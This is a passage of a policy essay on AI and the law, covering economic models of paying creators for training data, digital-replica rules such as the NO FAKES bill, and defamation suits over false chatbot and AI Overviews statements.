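Gans calls a model small if the provider can identify the content's owner and negotiate, as with a chatbot about one television series. As Coase showed for bargaining in general, the two sides then agree on training whenever it saves the provider more than it costs the creator, whoever holds the right. But the creator invests before negotiating. A creator without the right to refuse training has a weak bargaining position, expects a poor deal and so invests less.

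Gans gives formulas for a simple case in which the two sides agree to use the content. Let s be the chance that an AI user can get the content without buying it, and let g measure how much the content reduces training costs. The creator chooses a quality of (2 − s + 2g)/8 with copyright and (1 − s)/4 without it. If s is 0.2 and g is 0.5, quality is 0.35 with copyright and 0.20 without. The AI also improves because it learns from better content. Copyright still leaves quality below the best level for society, which would be 0.625.

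A large model is trained on too many works to negotiate over, so a right to refuse keeps the content out. Free use gives higher welfare if g is greater than s²/(2(1 − s)), where s is now the average across creators. With s at 0.2, the threshold is only 0.025, so even a small saving in training costs justifies free use. With s at 0.8, the threshold is 1.6, so free use gives higher welfare only if the content is extremely useful for training.

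Gans finds that a third rule can do better than either. Under it, developers may train on everything, and creators whose losses pass a threshold can later claim their full lost profits. If the threshold is close to zero, creators invest almost as much as they would with a right to refuse, and developers still use every work. This is a liability rule in Calabresi and Melamed's terms, though Gans calls it a form of fair use.

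Such a rule works only if AI providers can pay and courts can measure each creator's lost profits. It therefore suits a newspaper whose readers get a particular article from a chatbot more than it suits a novelist who loses readers to machine-written fiction.

*Neither Consent nor Property* (Zhang and Zhu, 2025) also supports payment after harm. It simulates a market in which Chinese hospitals sell data to AI firms. The hospitals and firms bargain in pairs on a map of 14,526 cells, and enforcement is stricter where trade is busiest. A rule requiring informed consent did not increase trade or give the highest welfare. Welfare was highest when the buyer was liable for harm, such as the re-identification of patients, because the buyer controls the data after the sale and can protect it most cheaply.

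The comparison with creators is loose, because an AI firm can prevent a leak of patient records with better security, but security does nothing for an illustrator whose clients switch to AI. A leak is more like a chatbot repeating a song's lyrics, which the developer can try to block. Zhang and Zhu also lacked records of real transactions. They based the traders' behaviour on fieldwork from 2022 to 2025, but used language models instead of people in the experiment that estimated what buyers would pay and sellers would accept. Real hospitals and firms might pay or accept different amounts.

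### Why a right to refuse may not bring a good price

The creator in Gans's small-model case gains from copyright partly because the two sides split the benefits of a deal evenly. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) considers an uneven split. In its model, a single AI firm sets the price it will pay each creator, even though creators have strong individual rights and bargaining costs nothing.

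In a simplified version, each unit of a photographer's effort adds $10 to the value of an AI model, and h units cost her h²/2 dollars, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Their joint gain is largest at 10 units, which are worth $100 to the firm and cost her $50. If the firm offers $10 a unit, she supplies all 10, but the firm pays out everything it gains. It does better by offering $5. She then supplies 5 units and receives $25 for work that cost her $12.50, while the firm keeps $25. Their joint gain is $37.50 instead of $50.

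The photographer could refuse the $5, but she would only make herself worse off. A right to refuse gives her a good price if she has another buyer or if many creators refuse together.

Dai and colleagues find that this underpayment discourages original creators most. They treat each work as an imperfect clue to the best answer to a user's question. Conventional creators tend to make the same mistakes, so a second conventional work adds little to the first, while an original creator's work adds something new. The AI firm's low price cuts the original creator's effort to about half the best level for society, as in the example. In a very large market of equally conventional creators, effort falls only to about 79% of the best level.

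They call this difference the "originality penalty". The best level of effort for society from any one conventional creator is low, because others are producing much the same thing, so the AI firm gains little by cutting that effort further. The best level is far higher for an original creator, and the firm saves money by buying less than that. The penalty does not mean that the firm pays less for each unit of original work.

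The problem may grow as AI improves. Conventional creators then rely more on AI, their work becomes more alike, and the firm pays less for new material. If original creators leave, even an unlimited supply of conventional work can't raise the AI's accuracy above a fixed ceiling. This part of the argument assumes that the firm pays everyone the same price and cares only about immediate profit. A firm that could recognise original work and pay more for it would have reason to keep original creators.

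Dai and colleagues propose countering the firm's buying power with an organisation that negotiates for all creators and combines a price per unit with a fixed payment. In the photographer's case, it could charge the firm $10 a unit and refund it $25. She would supply 10 units and keep $25 after her costs, twice as much as before, and the firm would still keep $25. The organisation would divide the money according to how much each creator contributes, so original work would earn a larger share.

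Collective licensing usually aims to cut bargaining costs, but this organisation would help even if individual deals cost nothing to negotiate. However, it would have to know each creator's effort, originality and other opportunities, which Dai and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

The model makes the market look worse for creators than it is. Its creators can sell only to the AI firm, so they stop working if training is free. Real authors also sell to readers, and a publisher with a valuable archive can invite several developers to bid. The results therefore fit an unknown illustrator better than a large publisher such as News Corp.

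### How payment can cost creators their customers

Paying creators for training data may reduce the number of people who buy their work, even when it raises their incomes. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies an online marketplace that sells creators' pictures alongside images from an AI trained on those pictures, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do.

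The comparison covers two regimes. In the first, creators who want to sell on the marketplace must let it train on their pictures, and they receive no extra payment. In the second, creators can opt out of training, and those who don't opt out get a share of the AI revenue. Because the second regime adds both payment and a right to opt out, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment. It also doesn't test a statutory licence, under which creators could not refuse.

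If creators aren't paid for their training data, a creator who sells too few pictures will leave the marketplace and take her data with her. The marketplace therefore keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough to attract customers. If creators receive a share of the AI revenue, they will stay even if nobody buys their pictures, so the marketplace can raise the price of those pictures and move customers to the AI.

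One of the paper's examples has two creators of different quality, who each receive 30% of the revenue from their own sales. In the second regime, they also share 30% of the AI revenue. The formulas give the following division of customers.

| Regime | Buy from the weaker creator | Buy from the stronger creator | Use the AI | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12.5% | 42.5% | – | 45% |
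| Training without payment | 5% | 35% | 60% | 0% |
| Payment with opt-out | 0% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 0% |

Payment takes away all of the weaker creator's customers and most of the stronger creator's, even though the AI is equally good and costs the same in both regimes. It also multiplies the weaker creator's revenue by about fifteen and the stronger creator's by about two and a half. Neither creator wants to opt out, because she would lose the AI income without winning back any customers.

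Consumers pay for much of this. The price of creators' pictures rises by almost 80%, and the marketplace charges AI users as much as they are willing to pay, so consumer surplus falls by about 95% in this example. Total welfare still rises by about 5%, because AI images match customers' tastes more closely.

Payment causes less displacement if the AI is hard to control, since customers who struggle to get the picture they want will go back to buying from creators. The two regimes would also differ less if the marketplace kept permanent rights to old pictures. It would then lose less when a creator left, so it would have less reason to protect her sales even without payment.

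How creators split the money can also affect who stays. Luo and colleagues first assume equal shares. If each creator's share instead depends on how much her pictures improve the AI, a weaker creator may earn too little to stay.

The result applies most directly to companies that sell both human and AI work. It could matter for a music streaming service or an online bookshop that offered its own AI-generated alternatives. A chatbot developer that has never sold novels has no sales of authors' books to protect, so paying authors would not give it this reason to drive their customers away.

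### Why the models disagree

Most of the differences in the models' results come from their assumptions about who sets the price and whether the two sides can negotiate.

| Model | Who sets the price | Can the two sides bargain? | Rule with the highest total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peukert | A regulator, or both sides with equal power | Yes, at a cost | Statutory licence |
| Gans, small models | Both sides, with equal power | Yes | Right to refuse |
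| Gans, large models | A court, after the harm | No | Damages for lost profits, if the AI provider can pay |
| Dai and colleagues | One AI firm | Yes, at no cost | Collective bargaining |
| Luo and colleagues | A marketplace | Creators accept its terms or leave | Payment with opt-out |

Peukert disagrees with Dai and colleagues most directly about bargaining power. In Peukert's model, stronger creators make AI expensive for its users. The outcome best for creators earns them $43.0 billion but reduces total welfare to $63.6 billion. In Dai and colleagues' model, creators are too weak, and a stronger joint organisation corrects the low prices the AI firm pays them without overcharging users. Collective bargaining is therefore most useful to illustrators and other individuals who can't find a second buyer. It is harder to justify for large publishers, which already have bargaining power and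 might use a joint organisation mainly to raise prices.

Libraries provide some evidence on bargaining costs. The European Parliament study cites a 2010 estimate that finding owners and clearing rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning the works. About 13% of in-copyright books in the EU were orphan works, whose owners nobody could identify or find, and the share reached 95% among early twentieth-century newspapers. A right to refuse would keep much of this material out of training even if its owners had no objection. A publisher's new novels don't have this problem, so Gans's small-model case is the better guide for them.

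The best policy in these models also depends on whose welfare counts. Peukert's licence is best for a government that cares mainly about cheap and useful AI, because consumers receive almost all of the benefit. A government that wanted creators to share in the profits of AI might accept lower total welfare. In Luo and colleagues' example, total welfare and creators' incomes both rise while consumers lose nearly all of their benefit, so a ranking by total welfare does not show a large transfer between groups.

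Total welfare in Peukert's model also leaves out the value some people place on refusing. If a poet opts out because she doesn't want a machine to imitate her, whatever the fee, the model includes only what AI users lose from the gap in the training data.

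## Who controls AI copies of a person's face and voice?

A poet who would refuse any fee for AI training has an even stronger case for a right to refuse when someone wants to copy her face or voice. The copier knows whose permission it needs, and a court would struggle to price what she loses. Most laws on digital replicas therefore start by requiring consent. They differ over how much control a person can sign away and what happens once a replica is online.

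Many American states have long recognised a right of publicity, which lets people object when others exploit their identity without permission. Eight states have newer laws aimed at AI replicas, according to Byte Back (2026). A bill in Congress, the NO FAKES Act, would create a national right.

### Why consent suits a face better than a library

A company that wants to clone an actor's voice can get permission through a single negotiation with her agent. Transaction costs are therefore low, whereas for training data they are high enough to favour a liability rule.

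Courts are also likely to undervalue the loss. Suppose a company puts a teacher's face in a pornographic film, and a court awards her the $500 that an unknown model would have charged, though she might have refused $500,000. The usual fee is a very poor measure of her loss, because people who accept it mind appearing in such films less than she does.

Damages cannot repair some of the harm done by AI copies. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024), Senator Ted Cruz described a high school student who used AI to "nudify" a classmate's picture and shared the result with the school. The girl spent a week begging her parents not to send her back. Damages could pay for her to attend a different school, but her classmates would still remember the picture.

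Other replicas mostly cost their subjects money. In 2023 an anonymous songwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI vocals imitating the singers Drake and The Weeknd. It drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it. A court could estimate a reasonable fee for that use far more easily than it could put a dollar value on the schoolgirl's humiliation, so the case for a veto is weaker here, though singers may still care which songs they appear to sing.

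A likeness can also have more than one claimant. In *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, Popp interviews the law professor Jennifer Rothman, who recalls a dispute over robots that a company based on two characters from the sitcom *Cheers* and put in airport bars. The studio owned the characters, but the actors who had played them sued over the use of their faces. An appeals court let the claim go ahead, leaving a jury to decide whether the robots looked like the actors. A company in that position may need permission from both the studio and the actors.

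### What the NO FAKES bill provides

NO FAKES stands for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe. The 2026 bill is the fourth version in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced it with colleagues on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee then revised it, and the revised text is the second half of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

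The bill covers "highly realistic" computer-made representations that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. It would not cover a cartoon or a replica that is never published. Paul Hastings' *The Next Music Asset* points out that the bill is narrower than a general right of publicity. State law would still govern an ordinary photograph on a coffee mug, for example.

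| Clause | What it provides | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right to authorise | Publishing a replica requires the right holder's permission | Property rule |
| Ban on transfer | A living person cannot sell the whole right, and creditors cannot seize it | Inalienability rule |
| Limits on licences | An adult's licence lasts at most ten years and must describe the intended uses | Property rule with an inalienable part |
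| Rights after death | Heirs may sell or license the right for a limited period | Property rule |
| Injunctions and punitive damages | A court may stop the use and punish malice or fraud | Property rule |
| Fixed damages | The violator owes a set sum per work, or the actual loss plus profits if that is more | Liability rule if the sum is close to a normal fee; property rule if it is far above |
| Platform safe harbour | A platform that removes a replica after notice owes nothing | Neither; the platform does not pay for earlier harm |
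| Exceptions | News, satire and some other uses need no permission | Property rule in the user's favour, as under rule three |

After a person dies, the right lasts ten years. Heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show recent authorised public use. The continued sale of an old album counts as use, so a famous singer's heirs could renew without licensing any replicas. But if a private person's family refuses every use because they find replicas distasteful, they have no public use to show and lose the right after ten years.

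The fixed damages are $5,000 per work for an individual and $25,000 for a company that is not an online platform. Suppose a voice actor normally charges $2,000 for an advertisement. A company that clones her voice instead saves $2,000 but risks owing $25,000, so cloning is cheaper only if the chance of having to pay is below 8%. For a film star who charges $5 million, a $25,000 award would be far less than the fee the advertiser avoided. She could instead claim her actual losses and the advertiser's profits, and ask for an injunction.

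Fixed damages matter most to people whose faces have no market price. Rothman told Popp that many existing laws provide no statutory damages, and that the sums in others may be too small to make suing worthwhile. A teacher who won under the bill would receive at least $5,000, and the other side would have to pay her reasonable legal fees. She would still have to show that whoever posted the replica knew it was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. If that person is a student with no money, she may collect little of the award.

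### Removal after notice

Under the bill, platforms that host other people's uploads would not have to look for replicas. They would become liable only after receiving a notice or court order, or if they deliberately avoided receiving one, and they could escape liability by removing the material as soon as technically and practically feasible. The victim would bear any harm done before the removal unless she could recover damages from the person who posted the replica. The bill would let her obtain a subpoena from a court clerk to identify that person.

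Rothman describes removal as a "whack-a-mole" problem, because someone else can repost the same video. The bill partly deals with this by requiring sites built around user uploads to remove later copies that match a digital fingerprint of the first, but the match has to be nearly certain. Some fingerprints change completely when someone crops the picture or trims a second from the clip, and the victim would then have to send another notice.

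A platform that makes a good-faith effort to follow these procedures would owe $25,000 per work if it still broke the law. One that makes no such effort would owe $5,000 for every display or copy, up to $750,000 per work. A clip would reach that ceiling after 150 displays or copies, so it would not be sensible for a large platform to treat the damages as a cost of doing business.

The companies that build general-purpose AI tools get much more protection. A tool's supplier is liable only if the tool is designed or marketed mainly to copy specific people without permission, or has little other commercial use. Rothman mentions a video made with Sora 2, OpenAI's 2025 video generator, that showed the actress Jenna Ortega as her character Wednesday beside a cartoon from *Family Guy*. Under the bill, the user who posted such a video could owe damages, but OpenAI would owe nothing merely for supplying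 the generator. The bill's supporters include OpenAI, YouTube, Disney, the large record companies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

In some cases, this makes the wrong party responsible for preventing harm. A developer can easily block requests for a named actress, while the actress has to find each video after someone has published it. But a developer liable for every replica might refuse to generate any realistic human face.

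### Can people sign away their own faces?

A property rule normally lets the holder sell the right. Rothman thinks this is dangerous when the right is to a person's identity. She told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that "no one should own another person", and objected that the two draft bills then before Congress would let a company control someone's voice and likeness forever. She wants the right to stay with the living person, even if that person would like to sell it.

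Later drafts of the NO FAKES bill barred people from selling their replica rights outright while alive, but Rothman replied that a broad licence can do much the same damage. In August 2025 she warned that a replica could lawfully appear in pornography, or do things that the person "had no real awareness were authorized". She also read the terms of service of X and Instagram as letting those companies use whatever people upload in any way they want, which could include making replicas of their users.

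A 19-year-old actor might be offered her first film role for $20,000, on condition that she gives the studio an exclusive ten-year licence to use her replica in "films, series, advertising and promotional material". She would still own the rights to her replica, but she would have given up the veto that made them valuable. The studio could put her replica in fifty commercials without asking her about any of them. She could not license a replica to a competitor, and she would earn nothing more unless her contract gave her a share.

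The drafters respond to this in the licence clauses. A licence must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, which should rule out a term that lets a website do anything it likes. The version introduced in May accepted the signature of an adult's authorised representative, but the committee's revised version requires the adult to sign personally. A child's licence lasts at most five years, ends at 18 and needs a court's approval. ITIF's *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* argues that the ban on complete transfer protects performers from coercion by studios and agents.

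These limits would stop the worst contracts but probably not the 19-year-old's. Her licence lists four kinds of use, and the bill does not define how specific a description must be. American law generally treats a click on "I agree" as a signature, so a social network could also try again with a longer and more precise list. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also considers the safeguards for performers insufficient.

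The bill allows a finished work to stay in use, on the licence's terms, after the licence expires. This is reasonable for a film, which would be hard to finance if it had to be withdrawn after ten years. But the same clause seems to apply to licences for minors. If a 16-year-old athlete's parents and a court approved a licence for sports advertisements, the company could not make new advertisements after she turned 18, but it might be able to keep showing the old ones.

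Rothman considers student athletes especially vulnerable, because agents now approach some of them in middle school and they have no union. The bill's time limits and other formalities don't apply to licences governed by a collective agreement on replicas. The exemption relies on unions to bargain for protections at least as good, which is more plausible for SAG-AFTRA's members than for performers who have to sign before they can join the union.

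Limits on selling also hurt an actor who needs money now, because a shorter licence sells for less. If a replica would earn a studio $10,000 a year for 30 years, permanent rights are worth up to $300,000 before discounting, and a ten-year licence is worth up to $100,000. In return, the actor can sell again at 29, and if she has become famous by then, the increase in value will go to her rather than the studio.

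Calabresi and Melamed gave two reasons for inalienability that apply here. A sale may harm outsiders, and people may want protection from their own later weakness, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Rothman makes a version of the first argument when she says the public will not be able to tell real performances from fake ones. Limiting licences addresses this problem only indirectly, because a replica can mislead an audience just as badly when its subject agreed to it. A label would help more, but the bill does not require one on licensed replicas.

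### Tennessee, California and Denmark

Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect on 1 July 2024 and added voices to a state law that already protected names and images. One supporter of the NO FAKES bill says it emulates the Tennessee law, but the two differ on how a person can sell the rights to their voice and image. Tennessee treats these rights as property that can be freely transferred, so a singer can sell them outright while alive. A company that bought them could refuse permission to everyone, including the singer.

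The bill would leave this in place, because it preserves digital-replica claims that existed under state law on 2 January 2025. A record company might therefore own a singer's Tennessee right while she kept the federal one, and each could block a replica that the other had approved. Such overlapping claims, which Rothman calls an "identity thicket", recreate the holdout problem that likeness was supposed to avoid.

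Since 2025, California has made a contract clause that lets a replica replace work a performer would have done in person unenforceable if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. A vague clause can therefore still be enforceable if she had a lawyer. This rule may help the 19-year-old actor more than the federal bill's wording, because a lawyer could remove commercials from the permitted uses before she signed. It doesn't help her if she can't afford a lawyer and the studio's description is specific enough.

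A second California law protects performers for 70 years after death and sets minimum damages of $10,000 for unauthorised replicas in films and recordings. New York extended its protection of dead performers in December 2025. According to Bigman's *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, the state used to forbid only commercial exploitation of dead performers, but its law now also covers replicas in audiovisual works, recordings and live musical performances. The extension came after the federal bill's cut-off date, so the bill would probably override much of it.

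In 2025, Denmark's government proposed using copyright law to let anyone demand the removal of a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or body that someone had published without their consent. They could also seek compensation. Parody and satire would remain lawful, and protection would last until 50 years after death. Unlike California's contract rule, the proposal covers people who have never performed for money. Its main remedy is removal, which a schoolgirl or a teacher is likely to want first.

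| Law or proposal | Main remedy | What consent can permit |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES bill | Removal, damages and injunctions | Described uses, under licences of up to ten years |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Damages and injunctions | Any lawful use, including outright sale of the right |
| California's contract rule | The clause is unenforceable | Described uses, or vague ones if a lawyer or union took part |
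| Denmark's 2025 proposal | Removal and compensation | Publication of the imitation |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removal within 48 hours and criminal penalties | Publication of intimate images of adults |
| EU nudification ban | The tool is kept off the market | Intimate images of adults |

### When consent counts, and when it cannot

The firmest rules cover sexual images. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reports that President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to share intimate images without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of the victim's notice, according to Capitol Releases. The removal duty has applied since May 2026.

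A fixed deadline is easier to enforce than the NO FAKES bill's "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", but two days is still long enough for a picture to spread through a school. The Act gives the victim no new right to sue for damages. Prosecutors bring the criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues platforms that don't remove images. If neither pursues her case, she can't use the Act to make anyone pay.

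The European Union acts earlier, by banning the software. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the ban covers tools that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and tools that make child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026 as part of the AI Act, which also imposes other duties, such as labelling deepfakes.

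The ban works like a property rule for adults, because an AI-made nude portrait is lawful if the person shown agrees to it. For children it is an inalienability rule, because neither the child nor a parent can consent at any price. The TAKE IT DOWN Act similarly makes consent a defence for images of adults but not for images of minors.

Regulating the tool also closes a gap in the NO FAKES bill, whose liability for suppliers depends on replicas of "specifically identified" individuals. A nudification app works on any photograph a user uploads, so its maker could argue that the app wasn't designed to copy anyone in particular. The European approach is harder to apply to general image generators, which can make the same pictures unless their developers prevent it.

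### Satire, news and the cost of caution

A person who can refuse replicas can also suppress some speech. A politician, for example, might license a flattering replica and forbid a mocking one. The NO FAKES bill therefore exempts satire, parody, criticism, news and documentaries, but with conditions. Satire must be "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest, and a replica in the news must be relevant to the story. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

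Bigman, writing about the 2025 version, notes that its exceptions for news and satire are narrower than New York's, which cover parody and commentary whether or not they serve the public interest. Unlike California, New York also lets film-makers portray dead performers as themselves with some fictionalization. The wording of these exceptions matters because satirists have to predict how a judge will read it before they post anything.

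The larger risk is that platforms will remove lawful material without waiting for a judge. Suppose a platform earns ten cents in advertising from a satirical clip, and its lawyers see a 1% chance that a court would find the clip unlawful. Leaving the clip up has an expected cost of $250. The bill reduces damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica. But a satirical deepfake is plainly a replica, so a platform would not get the reduction for reasonably believing that the clip was protected satire.

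The person who posted the clip can object only by signing in person before a notary and agreeing to accept a lawsuit, so an anonymous critic would have to give up anonymity. The platform may then choose to restore the clip, but only after at least 14 days, so a parody removed ten days before an election could not return until after the vote.

The bill discourages false complaints with a penalty of at least $25,000 per notice. It also treats failure to consider the satire exception in good faith as a knowing misrepresentation. This is stronger protection than critics of takedown systems usually get. But someone has to sue to collect the penalty, and an amateur comedian may decide a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble.

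ITIF worried that a video game player might create a character who closely resembled a real person, and that game companies would respond by restricting character customisation. The committee partly addressed this by excluding characters that players make inside a game from the definition of user uploads. It also added a defence for purely coincidental resemblance to someone who isn't publicly known or whose likeness has no commercial value.

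Free speech is also the stated reason the bill stalled. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. RightsTech's *A NO FAKES Act for Every Face in the Crowd?* quotes Senator Mike Lee, who voted for the bill but warned that it might "inadvertently chill free speech". On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the bill might cover AI videos like those President Trump shares, or satire from *The Onion*.

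Cruz's objection blocked the shortcut, but the bill could still pass by an ordinary vote. In June, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration was offering to support the bill and some online safety measures if Congress blocked state AI laws. Democrats then won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it must start again, although it has had sponsors from both parties throughout.

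### One right or several claims?

RightsTech doubts that Congress needs to create a new form of property to deal with deepfakes. The law punishes money laundering without giving anyone a property right in the banking system. A federal law could similarly forbid using replicas for fraud, sexual abuse or commercial exploitation without making a person's face property. RightsTech accepts that performers may deserve something like intellectual property in their voices, because their work makes those voices valuable. It finds such a right odd for people who have never sold their likeness and never intend to.

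Telephone scams support this argument. Suppose a caller clones a grandson's voice and uses it to persuade his grandmother to send $5,000. The NO FAKES bill gives the claim to the owner of the voice, so the grandson might sue but his grandmother could not. Even his claim is doubtful, because the bill covers replicas made available to the public and this was a private call. Fraud law gives the claim to the grandmother, for the $5,000 she lost.

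In another case, police in Maryland arrested a school's athletic director after he used AI to make a recording in which the principal appeared to insult students and staff. The principal complained that people believed he had said those things, a harm that defamation law addresses. A right to license his voice would help him get the recording removed, but the harm has little to do with lost licence fees.

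Separate claims also let lawmakers choose a suitable rule for each harm, instead of designing one right that record companies can readily buy but a 16-year-old can't sign away. A singer could have a right that she can license, an adult in a sexual image could have it removed quickly, backed by criminal law, and such images of children could be banned regardless of what anyone had signed.

The drawback is that some replicas cause none of the listed harms. Imagine a man who publishes a chatbot that reads recipes in his former girlfriend's voice, labels it as AI and charges nothing for it. Nobody is deceived, the content isn't sexual and she has lost no income. She may still hate it, and under the NO FAKES bill she could have it taken down without explaining why. RightsTech admits that it has no complete alternative. Rothman thinks Pennsylvania's common law might already cover uses that bring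 no commercial gain, as long as they give the person using the voice some advantage, but the former girlfriend would have to hire a lawyer to find out whether it covers the chatbot.

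## What can people demand when an AI system's output harms them?

Someone who finds a clone of her voice online can usually blame a person who chose to copy it. But when a chatbot generates a false claim that someone committed a crime, nobody at the company decided to accuse that person, who usually finds out after others have read the answer. Because the victim had no chance to refuse beforehand, she can ask only for money or a court order to stop, and American courts are much more willing to award money.

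### False accusations

Defamation law gives damages to people whose reputations suffer from a false statement. In the United States, they must also prove fault. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that those responsible knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A public figure therefore cannot recover damages for a merely careless falsehood, as under rule three, but can for a deliberate one, as under rule two. The test is awkward to apply to AI because the developer has usually never seen the sentence that led to the lawsuit.

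OpenAI won an early defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, according to ABA Journal, and the judge found neither negligence nor actual malice. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, adds that Walters could not have recovered any damages.

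AEI (2025), an American think tank, approved of the ruling because it rewards companies for warning users and for trying to reduce errors. But it rewards warnings much more strongly, since a warning costs almost nothing and appears under every answer. Readers who see the same warning below a hundred correct answers will probably stop noticing it.

Companies are in a weaker position when the victim had already complained to them before the harmful output appeared. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products, including claims that he had been accused of rape and had shot a man. Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July 2026. Starbuck says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that Google's legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the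 people responsible for the outputs read those letters and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

The ruling is a modest victory, because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim could possibly succeed. Adams accepted, for now, statements generated by Google's AI that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately engineered it to damage people like him. A chatbot's output is poor evidence of how it was designed, so both allegations may fail when the two sides exchange evidence. Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing proof of what particular people at Google knew. He had already sued Meta over similar falsehoods. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias. By that autumn, no US court had awarded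 damages for defamation by a chatbot.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the best chance of winning damages. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm. One customer then cancelled a $150,000 contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

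The case also shows how hard it is to put a price on a reputation. Wolf River said it lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Homeowners who read the summary and never call leave no record of the lost business, as a cancelled contract would.

Complaining does not always end the errors. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a suit against Google by James Keene, a former FBI operative. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" after he complained, but other false descriptions allegedly followed, including one in September 2026 of him as a former drug kingpin. That month a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case go ahead, and he filed an amended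 complaint in October.

A complaint can change which rule applies. A developer that took reasonable care owes nothing for an error it didn't know about, as under rule three. If it ignores a complaint and the error continues, it may have to pay, as under rule two, but the complaint doesn't give the victim a veto.

### Why American courts seldom ban a false statement

US courts call an order that forbids speech in advance a "prior restraint" and presume that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Before a trial, a judge may not know whether the statement is false, and an order could silence someone who is telling the truth. Courts award damages only after finding the statement false, which avoids that risk. Many courts will now forbid a person to repeat a statement once a trial has shown it to be false and defamatory, but the victim may wait years for such an order.

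Such an order would also work less well against an AI company than against a newspaper. An editor can easily leave out one sentence, but if a court ordered Google not to repeat the claim that Keene murdered three women, Google's model might still call him a drug kingpin. An order broad enough to prevent every variation would probably also block some true statements. Meta voluntarily tried a broad approach when it "blacklisted" Starbuck's name. According to Fortune, Starbuck said this didn't solve the problem, because Meta's AI still included his name in news stories and users could then ask about him.

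German courts are more willing to order a company to stop. The Australian university UTS (2026) reports that the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google after AI Overviews wrongly linked two local publishers to scams. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the publishers had already sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the summaries. The court rejected Google's argument that the summaries were not its own content. Foo (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

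While the injunction stands, a property rule protects the publishers against these particular claims. Google can probably obey it easily, since it could show ordinary links to anyone who searches for the two companies. A chatbot developer would find a similar order harder to follow, because users can reach the same subject through many different questions.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

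Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook, even if Facebook leaves the post up after a complaint.

Section 230 denies immunity to anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content, which weakens any claim by an AI developer that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. Volokh and Bambauer (2026) argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that the statute does not protect AI-generated content. That seems right in Wolf River's case, because the company alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. A summary that accurately quoted a libellous web page would be closer to what Congress meant to protect.

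Google made three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case, and none relied on Section 230. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes another early ruling, *Bouck*, in which a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The decision does not bind other courts, so the question remains open, but developers would be unwise to count on Section 230 immunity.

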